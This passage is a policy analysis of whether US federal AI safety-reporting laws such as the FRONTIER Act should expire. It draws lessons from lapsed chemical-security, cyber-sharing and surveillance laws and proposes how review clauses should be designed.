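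If the federal law set only a floor, how long it lasted would matter less to states, because they could keep stronger duties of their own from the start. If Congress later repealed the federal law, those state duties would still be in force and companies would already be complying with them.

The White House is likely to object for other reasons. In its March 2026 legislative framework, it opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Having an Under Secretary rewrite the requirements for safety frameworks every year comes close to what the White House rejected. The administration would presumably find a permanent power harder to accept than a temporary one.

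All of these federal bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In early December, the FRONTIER Act's supporters and critics were still debating what Congress should do next, and there was no sign that the December floor vote Obernolte had hoped for would take place. If the bill lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and could then choose a different duration.

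Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the Energy Department information and access for safety tests before releasing the models. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

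Hawley and Blumenthal's timetable is more practical than the June draft's. It would give Congress about six years to turn the department's plan into law, while the tests kept producing evidence. Under the June draft, companies could have taken the first of the three years just to publish their frameworks.

### Whether a federal law should have a time limit

The best argument for a temporary federal law is that Congress knows little about what will work. It has never required safety frameworks or audits from AI developers, and the companies and their models may look very different in three years. Legislators who would reject a permanent law under those conditions might accept one they had to reconsider. A time limit also reduces the harm from a mistake, since a company with a useless form to fill in and a state that has lost a useful law can each expect relief on a known date.

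Ending the duties and the preemption together could also give developers and safety groups a reason to negotiate a renewal. Developers would want to keep a single national standard, and safety groups would want to keep the audits, which SB 53 does not require. But this works only if both sides would rather keep the federal law than lose it. A developer that disliked audits more than dealing with several states could wait for the law to lapse.

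Many state lawmakers think three years is too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the December conference, where he argued that states need to respond to new risks as the technology changes. His point is fair, given how fast the field moves. Under the June draft's timetable, a state that discovered a new danger in 2027 could not have regulated the development of the models responsible until 2030.

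The 203 state lawmakers warned in their letter that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The June draft distinguished between developing a model and using it, but the two overlap. A state rule against chatbots giving patients certain advice might force the developer to train the model differently. A company could challenge such a rule as regulation of development, and a state might drop it rather than pay for years of litigation. The rule would not necessarily return when preemption ended in 2030.

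Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in a Roll Call story. He objected that the draft would turn state protections from a minimum into a federal maximum. He may have said "generational" because he doubted that the three-year clause would end on time. Congress has repeatedly extended other temporary laws, including the Defense Production Act.

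Industry has the opposite worry. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same conference that "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" A temporary law would give companies one national approach until 2030, after which they might again face many different ones. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI adoption speeds up. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and because it covers far more than three years, it is of little use for judging the value of a short clause.

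Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC proposed at the conference that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between federal and state rules in the ordinary way. Such a law would hardly need an expiry date to protect the states' interests, because the states would have lost little.

If Congress insists on displacing stronger state laws, a time limit is easier to justify for the preemption than for the federal reports. States could use their restored power as soon as preemption ended. California, for example, could enforce SB 53 again without a new vote, because the law would remain on its books while federal law overrode it. Ending the reports would cut off information to the federal government just when Congress had to decide what to do next, and most states have no frontier AI law that could replace them.

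Trahan's office described nearly this arrangement in its summary of the June draft, where only the preemption had an end date. In the fourth year, companies would have owed reports to the federal government and possibly to several states. Industry would have had a strong reason to ask Congress to renew the preemption, and Congress could have asked for better reports in return.

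## Do expiry dates improve laws or only end them?

The three-year limits in the June draft of the Great American AI Act reflected an old argument that legislators facing uncertainty should pass a temporary law, see how it works, and vote again. Legal scholars have disagreed for decades about whether this produces better laws. Several American laws on reporting and information sharing have since reached their expiry dates, providing some evidence, mostly from individual cases.

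### The case for temporary laws

Expiry dates for laws have had supporters on both the left and the right. *Sunrises Without Sunsets*, a 1995 Cato Institute article by McKinley, lists Thomas Jefferson, the liberal justice William O. Douglas and the conservative judge Robert Bork among those who proposed some version of them as a remedy for obsolete agencies and rules. Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next.

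*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) makes the modern argument for expiry dates, which is that they help legislators learn. When a new risk appears, legislators have to act before they know how serious it is or which remedy works. A permanent law would preserve their first guess, because legislatures seldom return to a subject without a reason. A temporary law lets them act at once and guarantees another vote after a few years of experience.

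An expiry date can also encourage an industry to give lawmakers information. Gersen's case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised insurers federal money after a major attack. Insurers that wanted the Act extended had a reason to show Congress how their market worked. This incentive exists only if the industry wants the law, since a company that hopes a duty will lapse gains nothing by supplying evidence for keeping it.

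In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguished ordinary sunset clauses from experimental laws. An experimental law applies for a limited time to a limited group or region, so that officials can compare its results with those elsewhere. The legislature also decides beforehand what it wants to find out. If a law has only an expiry date, legislators may have no new evidence when they vote on whether to renew it.

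Some writers want rules on technology to expire by default. In 2012 the policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed that every new technology law lapse 18 months after enactment, a figure he took from Moore's law, the rule of thumb for how quickly computer chips improve. Under the timetable in the June draft, an 18-month limit would have given Congress six months of published safety frameworks to judge before the law lapsed.

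### The case against

Kysar (2011) argued in *Lasting Legislation* that legislatures should generally prefer permanent laws. Her main examples come from the tax code, where many tax breaks last only a year or two. Each renewal gives the companies that benefit a reason to hire lobbyists again, and gives legislators a reason to delay, since companies worried about losing a tax break donate to them. She also doubted that expiry dates give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

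Supporters of temporary tax laws claim that expiry dates restrain spending because Congress has to face the full cost at each renewal. Kysar replied that shifting budget baselines and exceptions to the "pay as you go" rules prevent this restraint in practice. The fiscal argument matters little for a reporting duty, which costs the government almost nothing beyond the salaries of the people who read the reports.

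Temporary laws also make planning harder. A company that does not know whether a duty will exist in 2030 may use contractors and spreadsheets instead of building a proper reporting system. Ginsburg and colleagues, who use a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, as an example, are more sympathetic to temporary laws but identify two drawbacks. People may have to adjust twice, once when the law begins and again when it ends, and the law itself may be of lower quality.

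Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, replied that Kysar's case is compelling for taxes but too broad as a general rule. They are probably right about lobbying. A tax break saves a particular company money every year, so the company will pay to keep it, but few companies would pay to keep a reporting requirement.

But a few legislators can end a temporary law on any subject by doing nothing. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, modelled renewals and concluded that they depend on whether certain key legislators would accept the policy as permanent. If Oh is right, a good record during the trial period may not save a law that one of those legislators dislikes in principle.

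A made-up example shows what has to be true for an expiry date to be worthwhile. Suppose a reporting duty has an even chance of being useful. A useful duty brings benefits of 10 a year, and a useless one wastes 4 a year. Over ten years, a permanent law that nobody repeals is worth, on average:

½ × 100 − ½ × 40 = 30.

Now suppose the law expires after five years, and by then the legislature knows whether the reports are useful. It renews the duty if they are and lets it lapse if they are not:

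½ × 100 − ½ × 20 = 40.

The expiry date adds 10. But a useful duty may lapse by accident, which would lose five years of benefits worth 50 in total. If the chance of this is p, the expected loss is ½ × 50 × p, or 25p. The loss cancels the gain when p reaches 40 per cent. If the legislature had an even chance of repealing a useless permanent law after five years, the expiry date would add only 5, and an accident rate of 20 per cent would cancel that. Without any evidence from the first five years, the legislature would be guessing again at the second vote, and the expiry date would add nothing.

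### The chemical security programme

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006 to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up the sites that store them. By the summer of 2023, it had extended the programme four times with support from both parties, most recently in July 2020, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*.

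The programme required any facility holding more than a set quantity of any of about 300 listed chemicals to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Quantity was a proxy for danger, much as training compute is in AI laws. CISA used the reports to decide which sites needed closer attention. It designated about 3,200 sites as high-risk, or 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 American facilities with hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026).

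High-risk sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering fences, access control and cybersecurity. They also had to keep records, report incidents and check staff and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew the programme for two years, Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The Senate was about to leave for its summer recess and could pass the bill quickly only if no senator objected. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying that the rules favoured big businesses that could afford compliance officers and that the programme duplicated other agencies' work, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

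After Paul's objection, the Senate could still have passed the bill by ordinary procedure, but that takes days of floor time, which the Senate did not set aside. Security experts told Chemistry World that they expected a renewal that autumn. In November 2026, more than three years after the objection, the programme was still lapsed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

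Most of the CFATS programme stopped on the day it expired. CISA announced in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* that it would no longer inspect facilities, help them comply or require them to report their chemicals. It also could not make them carry out the security plans it had already approved.

*CFATS Expiration*, an article by the agency in HS Today, reports that inspectors were making 160 visits a month before the lapse and that more than a third of those visits found security gaps. At that rate, the agency would have made about 6,400 visits between the lapse and the end of November 2026, and more than 2,000 of them would have found gaps. Because the agency no longer received reports from facilities, it had to estimate how many more had acquired dangerous quantities of chemicals, and it put the number at 180 or more in the first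 four months.

The agency, which was campaigning for renewal, said that about 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without a watchlist check in those four months. But according to a letter from the Department of Homeland Security that GAO published, the programme had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. At the same rate, 41,000 checks would have found about one. The figure of 41,000 by itself therefore makes the gap look larger than it probably was, although one person could be enough for a disaster and the checks may have deterred others from applying.

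Most of the companies' fences and cameras presumably remained. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* noted that some security measures might continue without the law. *After the sunset*, a study of expired laws, found that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it ends if that behaviour does not depend on enforcement. Information is harder to preserve without a law, because a 2019 report of what a warehouse contains is soon out of date, while a fence built that year still keeps people out.

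Nobody can say with confidence whether the lapse made facilities less safe. The agency told GAO in June 2026 that it had never assessed the effects. GAO considered analysing the old inspection and enforcement records itself, but decided they were unreliable because the agency no longer maintained them properly. Congress therefore lacks much of the evidence it would need to decide whether to restore the programme.

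The decline in expertise came later and had a different cause. In September 2024, fourteen months after the lapse, the agency still had 214 chemical security staff, 96 per cent of its authorised positions. A year later it had 52, after the government-wide staff reductions of 2025. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call. A permanent law might not have prevented those cuts, but an agency with a legal duty to inspect 3,200 sites would have had a better argument against them.

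The lapse also did little for many of the companies it freed from regulation. Only the government can check names against the watchlist, and the companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed called losing this service their greatest security problem since the programme ended. In September 2026 GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the department refused. Trade groups also feared a patchwork of state rules, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024). CISA said separately that predictable rules let companies budget for security, and that the sudden expiry had caused confusion across the industry.

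Paul's complaint about small businesses may well have had merit. An expiry date gives a critic like him a chance to demand changes, such as an exemption or a simpler form. But no bargain followed, and the duty ended for the largest companies as well.

### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the June draft would have extended until 2035, protects voluntary sharing and does not require reports. It shields companies from antitrust and other claims, and keeps commercial information confidential when they share it with officials. The Department of Homeland Security sent private companies 12 million warning signs and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025).

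Congress set the law to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, when much of the federal government shut down, and about six weeks later Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. That renewal ran until 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap spending law then extended the law to 11 December 2026.

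Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much sharing fell while the law was out of force. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the effect of the first lapse as apparently limited. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share cyber intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more. His own members had already decided that sharing was worthwhile, so they would be the least likely to share less.

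Companies had good reasons to keep sharing warnings. They receive warnings as well as send them, and many probably expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, which it did. Retroactive renewal works well for legal protection because courts can apply it to past conduct, but it cannot recover a warning that a cautious company decided not to send.

Another drawback of the short extensions was that Congress did not update the law. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February renewal changed only the expiry date. Daniel wants new definitions covering, for example, distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities,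 depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

The same stopgap also extended a power to charge fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Both chambers had held hearings on a bill to revise that law and renew the fees together, but with elections approaching, Congress extended the fees and postponed the revisions, according to the National Law Review. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators reconsider a law, but they can put that off as often as they like if they can change the date in one sentence of a spending bill.

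Paul is again the main obstacle to a long renewal, this time as chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the law. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials. Paul is angry about the agency's past work on online misinformation.

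A ten-year extension has broad support, and the House included one in its version of the yearly defence bill. In November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep it in the final text, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate had voted in July against starting debate on its own defence bill, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. If the defence bill fails, the extension's prospects may still improve in January. Roll Call wrote before the midterm elections that a Democratic Senate could negotiate an updated law, and Democrats have since won at least 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That majority would let a Democrat replace Paul as chairman.

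### Surveillance powers

The best evidence that expiry dates improve laws comes from surveillance law. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the FBI demand business records in national security investigations with an order from a secret court. Congress set the power to expire at the end of 2005. When Congress renewed it in 2006, it gave recipients a way to challenge the orders and required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the power's use.

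Later renewals, in 2010 and 2011, changed little. By then the National Security Agency was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The next expiry date, in June 2015, gave critics a chance to change the law. The power lapsed for about a day, and Congress then replaced it with a version that ended bulk collection. That version expired in March 2020 and Congress has not restored it, although the FBI could still use it in investigations that had begun earlier.

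A leak and a court ruling against the bulk programme brought it to light, which the scheduled renewals had not done. The deadline then made the leak and the ruling hard for Congress to ignore, because supporters of the power could not keep the old version simply by blocking a reform bill.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a similar history. Since 2008 it has let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and has required American internet and phone companies to help. Congress renewed it without major changes in 2012, but the 2024 renewal added rules on how the FBI could search the collected data for information about Americans, including requirements for sign-offs and written justifications. These rules gave the courts something specific to enforce. *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret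 Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a court later found the FBI was using search filters that avoided them.

Renewal became much less orderly in 2026. After a five-year extension failed in April, Congress extended Section 702 by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), and then again until June. The House passed a three-year renewal with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The bill also included an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, 2026). A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 47–52.

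On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218. Democrats opposed it because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background, as acting intelligence director. The provision lapsed the next day, the first time since 2008 that Congress had missed the deadline (Shutt, 2026, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*).

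Collection continued despite the lapse. The surveillance court approves the programme's rules once a year, and under a provision in an earlier renewal, each approval remains valid for its full term even if the statute expires. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027. The new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Some lawmakers still worry that companies will challenge their orders in court and stop cooperating in the meantime (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

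The administration had until 13 September to publish the court's ruling on the search filters, or a summary of it, but by late October it had done neither, so the public lacked a key document during the renewal debate. Trump had said he would oppose a renewal unless Congress passed his elections bill with it. In early December the two sides were still arguing over whether to put section 702 into the defence bill and whether to require warrants for searches of Americans' data, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

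Critics of surveillance gained concessions because the government badly wants to keep section 702. Officials say more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. A president who risks losing it has a reason to accept stricter rules.

### What state sunset reviews achieved

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states copied it within several years. These laws mostly apply to agencies and licensing boards, which expire on a schedule, typically every four to twelve years, unless the legislature renews them. Legislative staff or state auditors usually review each agency beforehand. Roughly a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

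Texas has one of the most active sunset review systems. According to its Sunset Advisory Commission, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977 and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more, out of several hundred reviews. It kept most of the others, often with changes the commission had recommended. Abolition is therefore fairly rare, and most of the reviews' effect comes from amendments.

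A Mercatus Center study explains this as bargaining. Many state legislators work part-time and know much less about an agency than the people who run it. An agency that could disappear next year has to answer their questions and listen to their demands.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of their 2025 statistical study, Jones and Quandt report that sunsets on agencies had the most consistent economic benefits, though the size of those benefits varied a lot between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only when legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they acted. Where legislators renewed rules out of habit, the expiry dates were symbolic. This evidence supports expiry dates more strongly than the federal cases do, but it comes from systems with scheduled reviews and staff to carry them out, and Congress had no comparable process for the chemical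 programme.

### The health department's 2021 rule

In January 2021, on the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services finished a rule under which most of its regulations would expire. A regulation would generally have lapsed ten years after the department issued it, unless officials had assessed it and, if it significantly affected many small businesses, reviewed it in more depth. Older regulations had a five-year grace period. *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, testimony by the Mercatus researcher Broughel, cited the rule in support of sunset reviews. The department used Broughel's work in its economic analysis.

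The department estimated that it had about 18,000 regulations. If only half had come due during the grace period, officials would have had to assess 1,800 a year, or about seven every working day. Any regulation they missed would have expired even if nobody objected to it, including food safety or health insurance rules that companies and patients relied on. Several local governments and health groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022, so it produced no evidence about how automatic expiry works. It does show how the risk of an accidental lapse grows with the number of rules an agency has to review at once.

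### What carries over to a duty on a few companies

A frontier reporting duty would be easy to review. Commerce's 2024 estimate put the number of companies above the thresholds at 15 at most, so one official could read every report they filed in a year, and the health department's problem would not arise. But a law that covers every frontier developer leaves no comparison group, so Ranchordás's kind of experiment would be nearly impossible. Legislators would have to judge the duty from particular cases, such as an incident report that led to a warning or a safety summary that prompted a useful question.

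Renewal would be riskier for AI reporting requirements because they cover so few companies. The chemical programme covered 3,200 sites and had its industry's support, and its renewal passed the House with one vote against, but it still lapsed. AI developers are fewer and much richer, and five companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than several thousand can. A developer that disliked the reporting duty might need to persuade only one well-placed senator to object.

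If the law expired, voluntary reports would probably not replace the required ones. Companies kept sharing cyber warnings because they got warnings in return, whereas an AI safety report mainly benefits the public. Some developers would go on publishing, as several did before any law required it. But the reports officials most need may come from a company that would rather not write them. If one of five developers stopped reporting, the government would lose a fifth of its information, possibly including the only report that mattered.

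The bargaining that improved surveillance law would also be harder to repeat for AI reporting. Intelligence agencies lose a power they use every day if Congress fails to act, so their critics can ask for a lot in exchange for renewal. An AI safety office would have less influence over Congress. If the companies preferred to let the reporting requirements lapse, they would be the ones seeking concessions, and could ask for fewer questions or longer deadlines.

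A useless report also costs a frontier developer very little. If a useless duty in the earlier example wasted only 1 a year instead of 4, the expiry date would add 2.5, and a 10 per cent chance of an accidental lapse would cancel that gain. An expiry date would justify a higher risk of accidental lapse in a federal law that also displaced state rules, because a useless version of that law would do more harm.

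The real chance of an accidental lapse is hard to estimate. Congress renewed the chemical programme four times, but it expired at the fifth deadline. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act dozens of times and revived it after each known lapse. A reporting duty for AI developers would be newer than either law and would have fewer people depending on it, so a 10 per cent chance of a lapse at each deadline does not seem pessimistic.

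## What must a sunset or review clause for AI reporting contain?

Careful wording can lower the risk of an accidental lapse and ensure that legislators have some evidence when the deadline arrives.

### How long the clock should run

A review clause for AI reporting should say when reviews are due, because without a date nobody can say that a review is late. Congress sometimes leaves this out. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021) gives the example of a rule that makes car manufacturers send the Transportation Department early warnings of possible defects. Congress told the department to set up periodic reviews of the rule but didn't say how often. By contrast, the Clean Air Act requires a review of air quality standards every five years. A draft report for ACUS (2021) called the results of past federal reviews "episodic and limited".

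The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) recommends more frequent reviews where the subject changes quickly and there is more to learn, and less frequent ones where each review costs more. Both considerations favour a short interval for AI, since the field changes quickly and a reviewer would have only a handful of companies to study. But a reviewer can learn little until companies have filed reports, and under a new AI law that takes a surprisingly long time.

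Suppose Congress enacts a law on 1 January 2027 that has the same deadlines as the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, but expires on 1 January 2030. The Commerce Department has 180 days, until 30 June 2027, to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing outside assessors. Large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire a compliance auditor. The largest of them must also hire a licensed assessor within a year of Commerce licensing the first one. If Commerce issues that licence six months after finishing the rules, the deadline for hiring an assessor is 1 January 2029. Assessors must report at least every six months, so the first compulsory assessments would be due around 1 July 2029.

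The table assumes that a review of the law is due one year before it expires.

| | Three-year expiry | Five-year expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Review due | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2031 |
| Law expires | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2032 |
| Published frameworks available to the reviewer | One year | Three years |
| Completed rounds of compliance audits | One | Three |
| Compulsory assessments of each of the largest developers | None | Three, with a fourth due that day |
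| The same, if the first licence comes a year late | None | One, with a second due that day |

With a three-year expiry, the reviewer would know what companies had promised to do and have one audit of whether they had done it. The assessments of whether the safeguards are good enough would come too late. Even if Commerce licensed an assessor on the day it finished the rules, the first compulsory assessments would arrive in the last days of December 2028, when the reviewer should already have finished writing. Some companies might hire an assessor early, but probably not the ones officials most need to know about.

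Agencies often miss deadlines for new rules. If the first licence came a year late, a three-year law would expire on the day the largest developers had to hire assessors, and Congress would have paid for a licensing system without ever requiring an assessment.

Congress could avoid this by starting the sunset period when Commerce issues the first licence. If that happened on 1 January 2028, a three-year period would end on 1 January 2031, and a later licence would mean a later end date. Commerce could then prolong the law by working slowly, so the clause would also need an outer limit, perhaps seven years from enactment.

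The day of the year on which the clause expires matters too. The Defense Production Act lapsed at the end of the federal budget year, and the chemical security programme lapsed just before the Senate's summer recess. A better date would be 30 June of an odd-numbered year, when the committees of a new Congress have been at work for several months and the next spending deadline and election campaign are still some way off. Fewer must-pass bills come up in June, so a renewal would be harder to attach to one, but extensions attached to such bills have mostly changed only the expiry date.

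### What happens if nobody acts

Under British law, regulations stay in force by default. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* usually requires a minister who makes regulations affecting business to include a review clause or publish a statement that a review would not be appropriate. If there is a review clause, the minister must publish the first review within five years and further reviews at least every five years. Section 32 keeps the regulations valid even if the minister neither included a clause nor published a statement.

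This protects the rules much better than it protects the reviews. *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026), by the Regulatory Policy Committee, the UK's independent regulatory watchdog, counted 47 overdue reviews in May 2026. That was down from more than 80 in April 2025 but unchanged since December 2025, because new reviews had become overdue while departments made little progress on the old ones. The committee had written again to the senior civil servants responsible, but it has few other ways to speed them up.

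If a duty lapses by default, an administration that disliked AI reporting could withhold the review, and Congress would then have to decide without it or let the duty expire. One safeguard is a single automatic extension of twelve months if the review is late or neither chamber has voted. Allowing only one extension stops an agency that supports the duty from prolonging it indefinitely by never finishing the review.

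A review can also be finished on time and lead to no changes. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes feedback into new policy as the stage of the regulatory cycle that officials too often miss. An AI law could require Commerce to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days, saying what it will do and when. Commerce can fix its own forms, but only Congress can change the statute, so the clause must also guarantee a congressional vote.

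Britain tried such a vote during the pandemic. Under the Coronavirus Act 2020, the government had to ask the House of Commons every six months to keep the Act's temporary powers in force. If members had refused, ministers would have had 21 days to end the powers. The Commons agreed each time, but ministers had to defend the powers in public at each vote.

The Congressional Review Act provides comparable procedures, though for striking rules down. Thirty senators can remove a resolution from a committee that has not acted on it within 20 days, and the Senate can debate it for at most ten hours. A reporting law could apply the same procedures to a bill renewing it. A single senator's objection could then delay renewal only briefly, and a simple majority could pass the bill without 60 votes to end a filibuster.

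Senators who accepted the original law only because it was temporary might object that the fast procedure makes renewal too easy. It would be fairer to limit that procedure to renewing or narrowing the existing duties. Adding new duties would require the ordinary procedure and 60 votes. Members should still be able to offer amendments on the subject of the bill, because otherwise the guaranteed vote would only extend the law without improving it.

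No statute can fully guarantee a vote, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. The House has already used that power to avoid votes that the National Emergencies Act requires. The president could also veto a renewal. Requiring a vote therefore works well against neglect and isolated objections, but less well against determined leaders.

### Who reviews, and what they may see

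The officials who collect the reports know the most about them but would be judging their own work. It would be sensible for Commerce to write the first account and for GAO to check it and report directly to Congress. GAO already has a role under the FRONTIER Act, but its yearly report covers only the market for assessors.

The reviewer could have trouble getting access to records. The bill requires Commerce to limit incident reports and summaries of internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know", and Commerce could argue that this excludes auditors from another agency. GAO has a general right to see federal records, but disputes over access can take months, which is too long for a review with a fixed deadline. The clause should name the reviewer as someone with a need to know. It should also let the reviewer see unredacted assessments, which developers and assessors would otherwise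 have to provide only to Commerce and the Attorney General, on request.

Companies may reasonably worry about leaks. GAO could read the most sensitive reports at Commerce's offices and put its findings about them in a confidential annex. The public version could still include how many incidents companies disclosed late and how often officials followed up.

Officials must also collect evidence for the review from the first day. The UK government's *Guidance for conducting regulatory post-implementation review* treats monitoring data collected while a rule is in operation as an important part of the evidence. For AI reports, a simple log would do, recording when each report arrived, who read it, what they asked the company, and what they did next. Without one, GAO could hardly find out in 2031 why nobody had acted on a warning from 2028.

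### The questions

The British Act requires every review to state what the rule was meant to achieve, how far it has done so, whether those aims are still appropriate and, if they are, whether a less burdensome rule could achieve them. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) also includes questions about unintended consequences and possible refinements. Another of the committee's guides, *RPC Case Histories* (2025), raises the question of whether low compliance shows that officials chose the wrong way to enforce the rule.

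These questions need some translation before a reviewer can apply them to AI reporting.

| General question | What to ask about AI reports | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rule achieved its aims? | Did officials learn about a danger early enough to do something? | Dates of reports, warnings and orders |
| Are the aims still appropriate? | Do the worst dangers still come from the models and activities that the reports cover? | Government tests and assessors' findings |
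| Could a lighter rule work? | Could officials use a document the company already writes for California or the EU? | The documents side by side |
| Were there unintended consequences? | Do companies run fewer tests, or write less down, because they have to report the results? | Audits and interviews with staff |
| Do companies comply? | Which incidents did officials first hear about from someone else? | Whistleblowers, assessors and the press |

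Unintended consequences are a particular concern for AI because a duty to report whatever tests a company has run may discourage it from running difficult ones. The reports would then become more reassuring every year, and a reviewer who read only them would conclude that the models were getting safer.

The law should state its aims, or the reviewer will have to guess them. An aim such as "to tell officials about a dangerous new ability at least 30 days before a model's release" is easier to test than "to promote transparency", because the reviewer can compare two dates.

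Statistics will not help much with so few companies. Five developers filing a summary every quarter would produce 60 summaries in three years. A reviewer could read all of them and trace what happened after each, which would be more useful than an average. A period without incidents should not count as proof that the reporting requirement failed, since having to report may have made companies more careful. But if officials asked no questions about any of the 60 summaries, the reporting form or the office that receives it needs changing.

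AI reporting laws should not copy the exemption in Britain's *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015*, which does not require a review of regulations that will expire within five years. A government could in principle renew a four-year rule repeatedly without ever reviewing it under the Act. A temporary AI law needs a review more than a permanent one does, because legislators have to vote by a fixed date on whether to renew it.

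### What should bring a review forward

Five years is a long time in AI. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by speeding up the assessment of individual companies. Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident. An assessor must also report within seven days of concluding that its earlier approval no longer holds, perhaps because a model has developed new abilities. If it reaches that conclusion on 1 March, its report is due by 8 March, the company's plan by 15 March, the assessor's opinion of the plan by 22 March, and the company's response to Commerce by 29 March.

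The clause should provide for an early review of the reporting law, to be finished within 90 days and followed soon afterwards by a committee hearing. Without such a review, Congress might not find out for years that the law had stopped working, even though officials would learn within a month that one company's safeguards had failed.

A serious incident is a fairly clear trigger for a review, especially one that the reports should have revealed and didn't. A jump in capability is harder to define, because companies and officials will disagree about what counts. One workable test is whether assessors at two or more developers report withdrawing earlier approvals within 90 days because of new abilities, since the problem would then probably extend beyond one company. This test would miss a jump at a smaller developer, because only the largest must have assessors, so GAO should also be able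 to start a review on its own judgment.

An early review should not make the reporting duty expire sooner. Otherwise an accident that triggers a review could end the duty just when officials have the most questions. The clause could also limit early reviews to one a year, so that a run of small incidents doesn't keep staff from reading reports.

### What has to outlive a lapse

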